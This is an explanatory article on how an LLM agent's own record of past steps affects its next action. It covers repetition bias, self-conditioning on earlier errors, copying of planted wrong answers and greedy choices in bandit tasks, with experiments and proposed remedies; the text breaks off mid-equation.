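# How an LLM agent's own history degrades its next decision

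## How an agent's record of its own steps enters the next decision

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task in steps. It writes an instruction to a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result, and writes the next instruction. Companies use agents to fix software, gather information from the web and operate other programs.

The model retains nothing between steps, so the program around it keeps a record of the earlier reasoning, actions and results, called the agent's history, and includes it in the text the model reads at each step. The history saves the agent from starting over every time, but it can also lead the agent to repeat an action that has already failed, or carry an early mistake into every later step.

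### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent which network port a project's test server uses. The agent has two tools, one that reads a file and one that lists the files in a folder. Its first context, which is all the text the model reads before producing output, contains the instructions, the tool descriptions and the question. The model writes a line of reasoning (the port is probably in the settings file) and an action, `read_file("settings.yaml")`, then stops. The harness, which is the program around the model, runs the call and receives an observation that the file does not exist. It adds the reasoning, the call and the error message to the end of the context and sends the whole text back to the model, which chooses its second action from this longer record. It would be sensible for the model to call `list_files(".")` next rather than repeat `read_file("settings.yaml")`.

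In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set the pattern that most agents still follow. They prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model, to mix written thoughts with actions. A thought only adds to the context that the model reads at later steps; it doesn't change the outside world or return an observation. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the best run with thoughts solved 71% of the games, compared with 45% for the best run with actions alone.

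Current products work in much the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent, where each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. This saves money because the server can reuse its earlier computation up to the first point where the two prompts differ. Harness builders thus have a financial reason to leave old mistakes in place, since an edit near the top forces the server to process everything below it again. But a single user request may lead to hundreds of tool calls, so Codex replaces the record with a shorter substitute once it passes a set size.

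Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOCR*, write the agent's choice as a probability:

aₜ ~ π(· | I, hₜ), where hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

Here I is the task instruction, each o is an observation, and each a is an action, including any reasoning the model wrote with it. The policy π assigns a probability to every possible next action, given the instruction and the history. The agent samples its action at step t from those probabilities. Once the harness has run it, the action joins the history for step t + 1, so the model's output becomes part of its later input.

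### From probabilities to an action

A language model produces an action one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a complete action is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens, so an action with three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. Researchers usually add the logarithms of these probabilities instead, because the product becomes tiny for a long action.

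The next token is then chosen by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, or by sampling, which draws at random according to the probabilities. In sampling, a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors probable tokens. Suppose, for simplicity, that each call in the example is a single token, and that the model gives 55% to reading `settings.yaml` again and 45% to listing the folder. Greedy decoding would repeat the failed read every time. Sampling at temperature 1 would repeat it 55% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to about 60%, and raising it to 2 lowers it to about 52%.

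Greedy decoding can therefore turn a slight influence of the history into a complete change of behaviour. If the failed attempt raised the probability of the same call from 45% to 55%, a sampling agent would repeat the call somewhat more often, while a greedy agent would go from never repeating it to always repeating it. A rise from 10% to 40% would not change the greedy agent's behaviour. Counts of repeated actions can miss a rise like this, which is one reason some experiments measure the probabilities directly.

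### Help, harm and three possible causes

History dependence means that a change in the history changes the agent's next decision while the task and its current state stay the same. In the example, the failed attempt to read a file adds the call and its error message to the history but leaves the project unchanged. The dependence is useful if this record makes the agent less likely to repeat the call, and harmful if it makes the agent more likely to. In the harmful case, the agent shows a repetition bias, which is a tendency to choose an action because it already appears in the history, whether or not it helps.

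Agents need some of their history, but it is less obvious how much. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) searched for small programs that update a short note after each step and discard everything else. Agents that read only the note took in up to 71% less text on ALFWorld and up to 57% less on ScienceWorld, a text game of school science tasks. Their success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than that of agents with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 5.3), so there was no detectable loss. Most of a full record in these games is therefore dispensable, although this does not show that keeping it is harmful.

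The first sign of harm appeared in the ReAct paper. Yao and colleagues read a sample of failed question-answering runs and attributed 47% of them to reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating its previous thoughts and actions. They suspected that greedy decoding caused the repetition. That may be part of it, but greedy decoding only picks the most likely continuation, which doesn't explain why a useless repeat would be the most likely one.

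One possible cause is the length of the record. Most LLMs are transformers, which move information between tokens by attention. At every token, each attention head in each layer assigns weights that add up to one across the tokens so far, and takes in information from them in proportion. A longer record divides the same total among more tokens, so the error message in the example might receive too little weight to affect the next decision when it sits among thousands of lines of other output.

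The record's content is another possible cause. A wrong file name, a false conclusion or a long run of similar calls could influence the next step, regardless of the record's length or who wrote it.

The last cause is authorship. The model wrote the earlier steps, and the harness marks them as the model's own, so it may treat them differently from the same words in a user's message. These causes can easily occur together, because a long run usually contains more of the model's own text and, if the task is going badly, more errors. Self-conditioning is a rise in a model's error rate caused by its own earlier errors in the context. By definition it involves both content and authorship, and the context tends to grow longer at the same time.

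### Changing one thing in the record

An edited-history test separates these causes. The experimenter fixes one decision point, prepares several versions of the history, and measures how the next step differs between them. For the second step of the example, the versions might be:

| Version of the record | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Failed call and error message removed | The baseline: how strongly the model favours `settings.yaml` with no attempt on record |
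| Unrelated text of the same length in their place | Length: a difference from the baseline comes with the extra text, since it says nothing about the file |
| Same call, but a neutral acknowledgement in place of the error | Content: a difference from the real record comes from the news that the call failed |
| Same call and error, presented in the user's message as a colleague's attempt | Authorship: the words are the same and the stated author is not |

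*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) follows this plan closely for the content question. Each test item keeps the instructions, the goal and the successful steps so far identical to the byte. It varies only the failed attempt, which is either left out or followed by an error, a report of success, or a neutral acknowledgement. The test computes the probability of the failed call under each version instead of sampling outputs, so the results contain no sampling noise. Gumaan creates the failed calls by damaging correct ones, for instance by dropping a required argument, so that every model faces identical items. Because the model under test never wrote the failed call in its record, this design can show little about the effect of authorship.

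An agent can read `settings.yaml` twice because it would choose that file even with an empty record, so repetition alone doesn't show that the record influenced the decision. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found this kind of repetition in a small transformer that they trained on a maze-like task. Five paths led out from a central point, one of them to the goal, and the model went back to the centre after each dead end. The training examples chose among the paths at random, but under greedy decoding the trained model kept returning to the same one or two, and its top choice at the centre was identical on 80% of consecutive visits. The second-ranked choice was also identical on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes it, which suggests that a good part of the repetition came from a standing preference learned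 in training.

### How language models copy

Researchers knew that language models tend to repeat text years before agents were common. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated sentences up to 100 times and recorded the probability a model gave to each token as the copies accumulated. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. After one earlier appearance, more than 90% of tokens had become more likely. With further copies, the probability rose almost continuously until it levelled off. Even strings of random words showed the effect. Under greedy decoding, this traps the model in a loop, because once it has repeated a sentence, it is even more likely to repeat it again.

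They found that sentences to which the model already assigned high probability gained faster and reached a higher ceiling. Text that a model produces by greedy decoding is also highly probable to that model, so it could repeat its own text more readily than other text for that reason alone, regardless of who wrote it. A test of whether authorship matters therefore needs to compare texts that are equally probable to the model, or keep the text fixed and change only the authorship label.

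*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) suggests that induction heads might explain most of what models learn from their context. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which tags each token with the token before it. If the text contains "cat sat" and the model later reaches "cat" again, the induction head attends to the token tagged "cat", which is "sat", and raises the probability of "sat". This works for any pair of tokens, whether or not the passage is true, useful or written by the model itself. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models with only attention layers, because switching off the heads reduced those models' ability to learn from context. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

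The evidence for that broader suggestion is weaker than the evidence for the basic mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled different heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Learning a task from a few examples depended mostly on another kind of head, which encodes the task compactly. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads that did not also encode the task reduced performance about as little as removing random heads. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models copy by two routes, one token by token and one by meaning. When enough of the token-copying heads were disabled, a model asked to copy a sentence paraphrased it. An agent could in principle use the second route to repeat a failed idea in new wording, which a search for identical calls would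 miss. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a more complicated mechanism in larger models that still matches an earlier sequence and retrieves what followed.

Later studies have also reproduced the reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured, with limits. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, observed it in a newer model family but found that the same looping text can have different internal causes. When the loop arose on its own after ordinary prose, the model's confidence was high from the first round. When the prompt had already shown the sequence twice, confidence started low and climbed, and partly different attention heads were involved. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) extends the effect to spoken dialogue. The more times the experimenters inserted the word "purple" into the context, the more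 often the models said it.

Adding more copies of a word to the context can make a model less likely to repeat it. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) gave 13 models up to 30 copies of a word and measured the word's probability at two positions. Directly after the block of copies, the probability rose and then levelled off in the three models tested there. One clause later, in a new sentence, it rose and then fell in all 13 models. Findings about looping prose therefore may not carry over directly to agents. An agent's next call resembles Wang's second position because an observation separates it from the previous call. But every call also opens with the same formatting and often the same tool name, which recreates the lead-in that Xu and colleagues found so effective. Tests on agents are needed to determine which similarity matters more.

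Some newer models still loop. Pipis and colleagues found little looping in several models tuned to follow instructions, but a lot in open reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. On competition mathematics at low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses and a related 32-billion-parameter model in 37%. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that verbatim loops occur mainly in long chats, in small models run on people's own machines, and in models compressed to save memory.

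### Acting on the probabilities

Some remedies change how tokens are sampled without changing the model. One is to raise the temperature. Another is to apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already occurred. Repetition penalties are a poor fit for agents, which often have to write the same file name many times. The method in *Don't Repeat Yourself* instead penalises a token only if it would extend a repeat of a sequence already in the context.

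Training changes the probabilities themselves. In preference training, the developer collects pairs of outputs for the same input, marks the better one in each pair, and adjusts the model to favour it more strongly. People often do the marking, but the pairs can also come from a rule. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) has the model write two actions for the same situation, one after reading a long history and one after reading a short history. The action from the short history counts as the better one, on the grounds that a long history leads the model to imitate its earlier replies. No one has to judge whether either action was right. The model is then trained on both actions with the short history as the input. The long history contains both more text and more of the model's own replies, so a gain from this training would not by itself show which of the two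 caused the problem.

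## Earlier mistakes cause new ones in a running sum

As a failing run continues, its history both grows longer and collects errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separates the effect of length from the effect of errors, using a task that requires only looking up a number and adding it to a total.

### The task

The first message gives the model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Every later message, or turn, names one word. The model must look up that word's number, add it to the running total and write the new total. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7.

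Most agent tasks require a model to plan its steps and know how to carry them out, as well as execute them. In this task, the user's messages provide the plan one word at a time, and the dictionary provides the knowledge. The model only has to execute the steps, so a bad plan or a missing fact can't explain a failure. Because the numbers span a wide range, a second mistake is unlikely to cancel the first by luck.

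Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given turn. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is right, whether or not the previous total was correct. If a model writes 87 for "alarm" and then 56 for "coach", the first turn is wrong but the second is right, because 87 − 31 = 56. If the model gets no worse at the task during a run, task accuracy still falls, but turn accuracy does not.

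The main experiment tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models in four sizes and Google's Gemma3 models in three, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn.

### What a constant error rate would predict

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps without an error is p multiplied by itself H times, or pᴴ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives

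H = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up to a whole step. H is called the horizon. For a success rate of 50%, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long. A gain that looks tiny on a test of single steps can therefore matter a great deal on a long task.

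Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A constant step accuracy of about 95.5% would give the same horizon, so we can't tell from the horizon alone whether accuracy was constant or declined. But turn accuracy started near 100% and then declined, so the formula's assumption of constant accuracy is wrong for these models. A horizon calculated from their first few steps would be too long.

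Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add pairs of them, stayed almost perfectly accurate over long runs. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. The full task, which combines the lookup with the running total, was considerably harder. The trends were the same at temperature zero, so unlucky sampling doesn't explain them.

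### Accuracy at turn 100 with an edited history

To find out why turn accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history is about the same length at every error rate, so a difference in accuracy comes from its content.

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose a model scores 99% on turn 1. At turn 100, it scores 90% if its history is error-free and 70% if half the answers in its history are wrong. The longer history accounts for 9 points of the loss, and the errors account for the other 20.

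Both kinds of loss appeared in the experiment. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct, and self-conditioning lowered it further as the share of wrong answers rose.

The evidence for the second loss is less confounded than the evidence for the first. On turn 1 the total is zero, so the model only has to look up a number. By turn 100 the total is typically in the hundreds, which makes the addition harder, so part of the apparent effect of length may come from larger sums. Comparisons between error rates at turn 100 largely avoid this problem.

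Artificial answers with wrong totals reduced the model's accuracy when they appeared in the conversation as its own replies. No version of the test presented the same totals as somebody else's work, so it is unclear whether the loss of accuracy depends on who appears to have made the errors.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the way language models are trained. A model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a long list of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The same ability lets a model follow examples in a prompt, where the user wants the pattern to continue. The next total is usually a number that hasn't appeared before, so the model would have to pick up something more general than a number to copy, such as that the answers in this conversation tend to be wrong. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment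 didn't test it directly.

An earlier reply can also steer a later one without being wrong. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open-weight models two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. He wrote "Yes" or "No" as the model's first reply and measured how the probabilities of its second answer changed. The two versions of the conversation differ by one token, so length can't explain the shifts. In every model, at most 17% of the effect remained after he removed a single pattern of internal activity shared across topics.

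### Model size and thinking

Larger models lost less accuracy to length alone. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 rose steadily with model size, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507) were nearly perfect. But all three still lost accuracy as the share of wrong answers in the history went up, so almost all of their loss at turn 100 came from those errors rather than from length. This makes sense if self-conditioning is a by-product of learning from context, because larger models are generally better at picking up patterns in their context.

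Switching on thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same at every error rate, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, may have weakened its tendency to simply continue the text. Or the model may be working out each turn afresh, since the harness deletes its thinking from earlier turns (which has drawbacks in other tasks). The thinking the researchers inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers, which favours the second reason without ruling out the first.

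Asking ordinary Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not stop them from getting worse as the error rate rose. The models stopped reasoning if their earlier reasoning was missing from the history, so Sinha and colleagues had to generate artificial reasoning to go with the artificial answers.

When told to check their previous total before each new step, Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking filled up their context and their accuracy later collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models given the same instruction hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

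The protection that thinking gave in the running sum does not extend to every task. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to verify each solution before writing their own. These are the results for hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition:

| Model | No wrong solution | One | Two |
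|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 18% | 21% |

This comparison used only ten problems, with 16 attempts at each, but most of the open models also lost accuracy in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Labelling the solution as wrong didn't fix this. Filtering the bad steps out of the solutions raised accuracy, but in some cases it stayed below the level reached without a wrong solution. Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh after finding an error. This raised its score with one wrong solution from 18% to 41%, still below the 52% it scored with none. The trained model also made less use of correct solutions.

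Qwen3-32B resisted wrong answers in the running sum but not in the competition problems. A likely reason is that in the running sum, a thinking model can ignore its old answers and work from the list of words, while the instructions for the competition problems made it go through a wrong argument before starting its own. If so, thinking protects a model more when it can work around old errors than when it has to think about them.

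### Keeping only the recent turns

A simpler remedy is a sliding window, which keeps the last few turns and drops the rest. Sinha and colleagues tested this on Gemma3-12B, with no thinking before each answer, and the model stayed accurate for longer when the window was smaller. A smaller window shortens the context as well as removing errors, so this result doesn't show which mattered more.

The window works here because the latest total already includes every earlier number, so the model can take the next step with only that total, the dictionary and the new word. In many other tasks, an agent may need a file name it found 40 steps ago or a list of what it has already tried. The window also doesn't correct a mistake in the latest total, so the model will go on adding to the wrong number.

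Removing old turns can hurt a model even when it doesn't strictly need them. In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) deleted the whole history at each step of three simple games and gave the model an exact description of the current state, which was enough to choose the best move. They adjusted the difficulty so that models of all sizes started from similar success rates. Deleting the history helped Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion.

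The effect of deleting the history also depended on the game. Deletion helped most in ListWorld, where the model removes items from a list one at a time and must track how their positions shift. It hurt performance in GridWorld, where the model crosses a grid while avoiding holes. Rakhsha and colleagues suggest that knowing where it has come from helps the model there. These models wrote out some reasoning at each step but had thinking switched off. Trimming an agent's history in a text game or a web shop involves the same trade-off.

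### Counting and recognising duplicates

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) combined both kinds of dependence on history in one task. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, received one record at each of 400 steps. Each record contained a short code, two numbers and a random string. The model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy the code and the string, and add the two numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead. The count depends only on the previous line, while spotting a duplicate may depend on a line from 300 steps earlier. The model's answers, right or wrong, stayed in its history.

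Across 20 runs, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and a repeat on a second machine gave the same result. But it got worse at recognizing duplicates. Serval found that the chance of a first such error at each step rose from 0.19% in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

That increase came partly from repeats 150 or 300 steps apart, which by design occur only later in a run, and partly from false alarms. The model wrongly reported a new code as a duplicate once in 3,860 opportunities during the first half and 39 times in 3,740 during the second. It missed repeats a few steps apart about as often early on as late.

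This decline does not seem to require earlier mistakes. Serval also counted only the steps before a run's first mistake of any kind, and the error rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. With so few errors, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the length of the record or the number of codes in it causes the decline.

The count stayed perfect, while accuracy on the running sum fell within a few turns. Serval attributes this to the count only ever going up by one, which lets the model continue an obvious pattern. The running sum requires a lookup and an addition of two-digit numbers every time. A long history full of the model's own output does not automatically damage every value carried through it, and the amount of work in each update seems to matter.

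When Serval put a block of irrelevant text in front of each new record, the counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines, but errors in handling the current record did not measurably increase. Each block was present for only one step and never entered the history, so the counter can fail without any change to the old turns.

In another test, Serval changed one of the model's earlier counts to a number ten too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. This differs from self-conditioning. After a count of 111 that should have been 101, the model correctly adds one to get 112, then 113, so it makes no new mistakes by Sinha and colleagues' measure of turn accuracy. A single error in a carried value can therefore make every later value wrong even if the model remains as reliable as before.

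The remedy was to state the right number. When each new message began with the last valid count, all 20 runs returned to the correct value within two steps. The same reminder also protected the counter against the irrelevant text:

| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counting error, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 |
| The exact count, at every step | 0 |

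A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of 15 runs that received it, 5 never recovered and only 4 stayed correct to the end.

A harness can easily keep a count and repeat it at every step, but an exact summary of what an agent has learned from reading a code base is much harder to supply. This remedy therefore suits values that ordinary software can track. The main results come from one small, compressed model. In tests of other Qwen3 sizes without irrelevant text, the counter failed in 14 of 20 runs at 4 billion parameters, in none at 14 billion and in 2 at 32 billion.

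### Wrong answers in earlier replies

Something like self-conditioning may be common in agents. Sinha and colleagues searched a published collection of failed agent runs for cases where the agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They found this in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are based on judgements from reading transcripts. Nobody tested whether the agents would have succeeded without the early mistake, so some of these runs might have failed anyway.

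Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, did make that kind of comparison, in conversations rather than agent runs. They asked a model a question, put a wrong answer in its reply, and asked the same question again, up to ten times in some tests. In another version, the user suggested the wrong answer. No one told the model that the answer was wrong. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

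Wrong answers in a model's earlier replies reduced the accuracy of the three large models by an average of 36% on coding problems and 37% on geometry problems. A wrong suggestion from the user reduced it by 45% and 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy still fell on the geometry problems even though it could do a limited amount of thinking, which is another sign that thinking doesn't fully protect a model. In three smaller models, one earlier mistake reduced accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five reduced it by 24% to 62%.

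Much of this was copying. On hard science questions with four options, a model that chose among the wrong options at random would pick the planted one a third of the time. After two planted mistakes, 45% to 87% of the seven open models' wrong answers matched the planted one, and after ten, 75% to 99% did. The running sum offers little opportunity for this kind of copying because the right total usually changes at every turn. In both experiments, errors in the record caused further errors, but the two probably don't measure quite the same thing.

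A model can copy a planted answer even when it is correct. Nam and colleagues supplied a correct but unusual program as Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer to each of five coding problems, and the model wrote the same program in all 50 attempts at three of them. A model can also copy an answer it was unlikely to give, since Nam and colleagues picked the wrong option at random in their multiple-choice tests.

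These results come closer than the running sum to testing whether authorship matters, because the wrong answer came from the user in one version and from the model in the other. Neither source was consistently more harmful. The user's suggestion did more damage in coding, but on controversial questions the models reversed their position in 28% of answers when the opposite view appeared in their own earlier replies, and in 18% when the user held it. However, the user gave the answer only once, while the model's replies repeated it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of authorship from that of repetition.

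To counter this, Nam and colleagues trained three small models on questions with wrong answers already planted in the conversation. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for answering correctly despite the planted answer. Compared with the same training without planted answers, this raised accuracy by 43% when the mistakes were in the model's earlier replies and by 60% when they came from the user. Preference training on similar material gave gains of 34% and 35%.

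The averages combine very different results. With three planted mistakes, Gemma-2-2B scored 88% on a set of school science questions after the new training and 71% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B already scored 95% on those questions and gained nothing, but it improved by about 18 percentage points on questions about people's thoughts and motives.

The training helped much less when the models had to recover from their own mistakes instead of planted ones. On a third attempt at the hard science questions, Qwen3-4B reached 54% after the new training, 53% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 54% with no extra training. Gemma-2-2B did benefit, reaching 35% compared with 27% after ordinary reinforcement learning, but on a second set of questions the differences were small for all three models. Nam and colleagues point out that a planted mistake can mislead a model on a question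 it can answer, and learning to ignore the mistake restores that ability. But a model's own mistakes tend to be on questions it can't answer anyway.

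## Agents in slot-machine tasks repeat their most frequent action

Repeating an action is sometimes the right decision. In most agent tasks it takes judgement to say when, but in a multi-armed bandit it can be calculated. The task works like a row of slot machines, called arms, each with a fixed average payout that the agent doesn't know. In each round the agent pulls one arm and sees only that arm's payout. It aims to collect as much as possible in a set number of rounds.

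### What a bandit shows about the use of history

Pulling an arm doesn't change the machines, so the state of the task stays the same while the history grows. In the standard versions, the order of the pulls doesn't matter, and the agent needs only two numbers from that history for each arm, which are how often it has pulled the arm and the arm's average payout.

The agent has to divide its rounds between the arm that looks best so far (exploitation) and arms it knows little about (exploration). A standard algorithm for this, the upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each arm the score

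average reward + C × √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm, and C sets how much the algorithm explores. Suppose arm A has paid 1 in six of ten pulls and arm B has paid nothing in its only pull. With C = 0.5 the scores are about 0.84 and 0.77, so UCB pulls A again. After ten more pulls of A with the same average, the scores are 0.80 and 0.87, and UCB gives B another try. Each repeat makes the next one slightly less attractive unless the rewards justify it.

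Early language models explored poorly in these tasks. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on five arms, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. When the prompt gave a plain list of past rounds and GPT-4 wrote no reasoning, it pulled the best arm only a few times in more than 60% of the 500-round runs. It explored reliably only when the prompt hinted at exploration, asked for reasoning, and replaced the list with counts and averages. It failed when the same prompt used the plain list.

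### Frequency bias and greediness

An agent may keep pulling one arm because that arm appears most often in its history, or because that arm has given the best rewards so far. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) call the first tendency frequency bias and the second greediness, and they separate the two in Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

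To measure frequency bias, the researchers let a random policy play between 2 and 10 rounds of a ten-armed bandit whose arms were coloured buttons. They then repeated the last action in that record up to 100 more times and computed the probability the model gave to each button. They summarised these probabilities by their entropy, −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which is 0 when one button has all the probability and about 2.3 when all ten are equally likely.

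They also sorted the model's choices into three groups, "frequent", "greedy" and "other". Suppose the record shows that green paid 0.5 once and blue paid 0.1 forty times. Blue is then the frequent choice, green is the greedy choice, and an untried button such as red counts as other. If the most frequent button had also paid best, they counted it as greedy, so every choice in the frequent group passed over a button that the record showed had paid better.

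The smallest model became more certain of the repeated button the more often it appeared, and it chose the most frequent button 96% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time, and the entropy of its choices rose with the number of repeats. It mostly chose the button with the best reward so far, which uses the record better but still leaves the untried buttons unexplored.

A random policy made the choices in these records, and the prompt presented them as a list instead of as the model's own replies. Frequency bias can therefore occur even when the model didn't write the record, although the prompt did describe the list as what "you" had tried or seen. The design can't separate the effect of frequency from those of length and recency, because each repeat also lengthened the record and the repeated button was always the most recent choice. Replacing some of the repeats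 with unrelated text, or moving them to the start, would have helped separate these effects.

The models were also greedy when they played for themselves. Over 50 rounds with ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons and the two larger models tried 65% when they reasoned in writing, and they tried hardly any new buttons after the tenth round. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. When the buttons were named with numbers instead of colours, the largest model tried almost 90% of them. UCB would behave identically in both versions because it doesn't use the names. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) treats this sensitivity to names as a general difference between LLM agents and bandit algorithms that can help the agent if the names are informative.

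Schmied and colleagues also asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the right arm in 87% of cases. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried. By the paper's definitions, the right arm in that 58% was always an untried one, so the model had worked out that it should explore but did not do it.

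Larger commercial models also stick to one arm. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 two arms that each paid out 25% of the time, and made them answer with a single token. At temperature zero, in between 90% and 97% of the 100-round runs, the model chose the same arm at least 80% of the time. After a round that paid nothing, the models switched arms only 3% to 9% of the time.

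What happened early in a run seems to have determined which planet the model kept choosing. A fixed preference for one of the names doesn't explain the repetition. The models almost always began with planet X, but Gemini-2.5 chose planet Y in 39% of all rounds, so a good share of its runs must have settled on Y. Repeating one choice didn't lower the expected reward, because the two arms were equally good. When one arm paid 75% of the time and the other 25%, all three models found the better one at temperature zero and chose it in at least 95% of rounds.

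### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning. The models wrote their reasoning, chose a button, and received its payout as the reward. In the smaller model, the share of frequent choices fell from 70% to 35% on records with up to 10 repeats, and "other" choices rose from 8% to 35%. Frequent choices remained common on records with many repeats. The model also tried about 12% more of the buttons than before training, although the number it tried fell at first.

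Giving the model an extra point for each new button it tried raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The most effective change, which needed no training, was to have the harness make the agent try every button once before choosing freely. With this change, the largest model came close to UCB. The models could evidently use the results once they had them but were poor at collecting them.

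Reinforcement learning can make an agent explore less. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on five-armed bandits, some versions by reinforcement learning and one on worked examples of the UCB algorithm. All the trained versions earned more than the original model, but they were also greedier, choosing the arm with the best average so far in 92% to 97% of rounds, compared with 65% for the original. In 5% to 9% of their runs, the trained versions never pulled the best arm again after round 150, which never happened with the original. That is only three to six of the 64 runs per version, but it happened in every trained version.

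One of the trained models had received a reward for matching UCB's choices, but in almost every response, its written reasoning replaced the total number of rounds in UCB's bonus with the number of pulls of that arm. With this change, the bonus of a neglected arm stays constant instead of slowly growing until the algorithm tries the arm again, so the model may never return to an arm that starts badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that exploration is rare in the training data, and that picking the arm with the best average earns the reward most of the time.

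Their prompts contained counts and averages instead of a list of past actions, so the models had no repeated text to copy. The two results are compatible if training moves each model toward behavior that earns more than its starting behavior. Gemma2 2B began by copying poor choices and had a lot to gain from trying other arms, while Qwen2.5 began by exploring more than it needed to.

### How a choice can pass for evidence

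Schmied and colleagues suspect that frequency bias comes from training models to predict text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) had already explained one way this could happen. A model that learns from people who know more than it does learns to treat their actions as clues to what they know. It can then mistakenly treat its own actions as clues too.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The training data come from demonstrators who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. A model that watches a demonstrator open the left box can apply Bayes' rule:

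P(prize left | opens left) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

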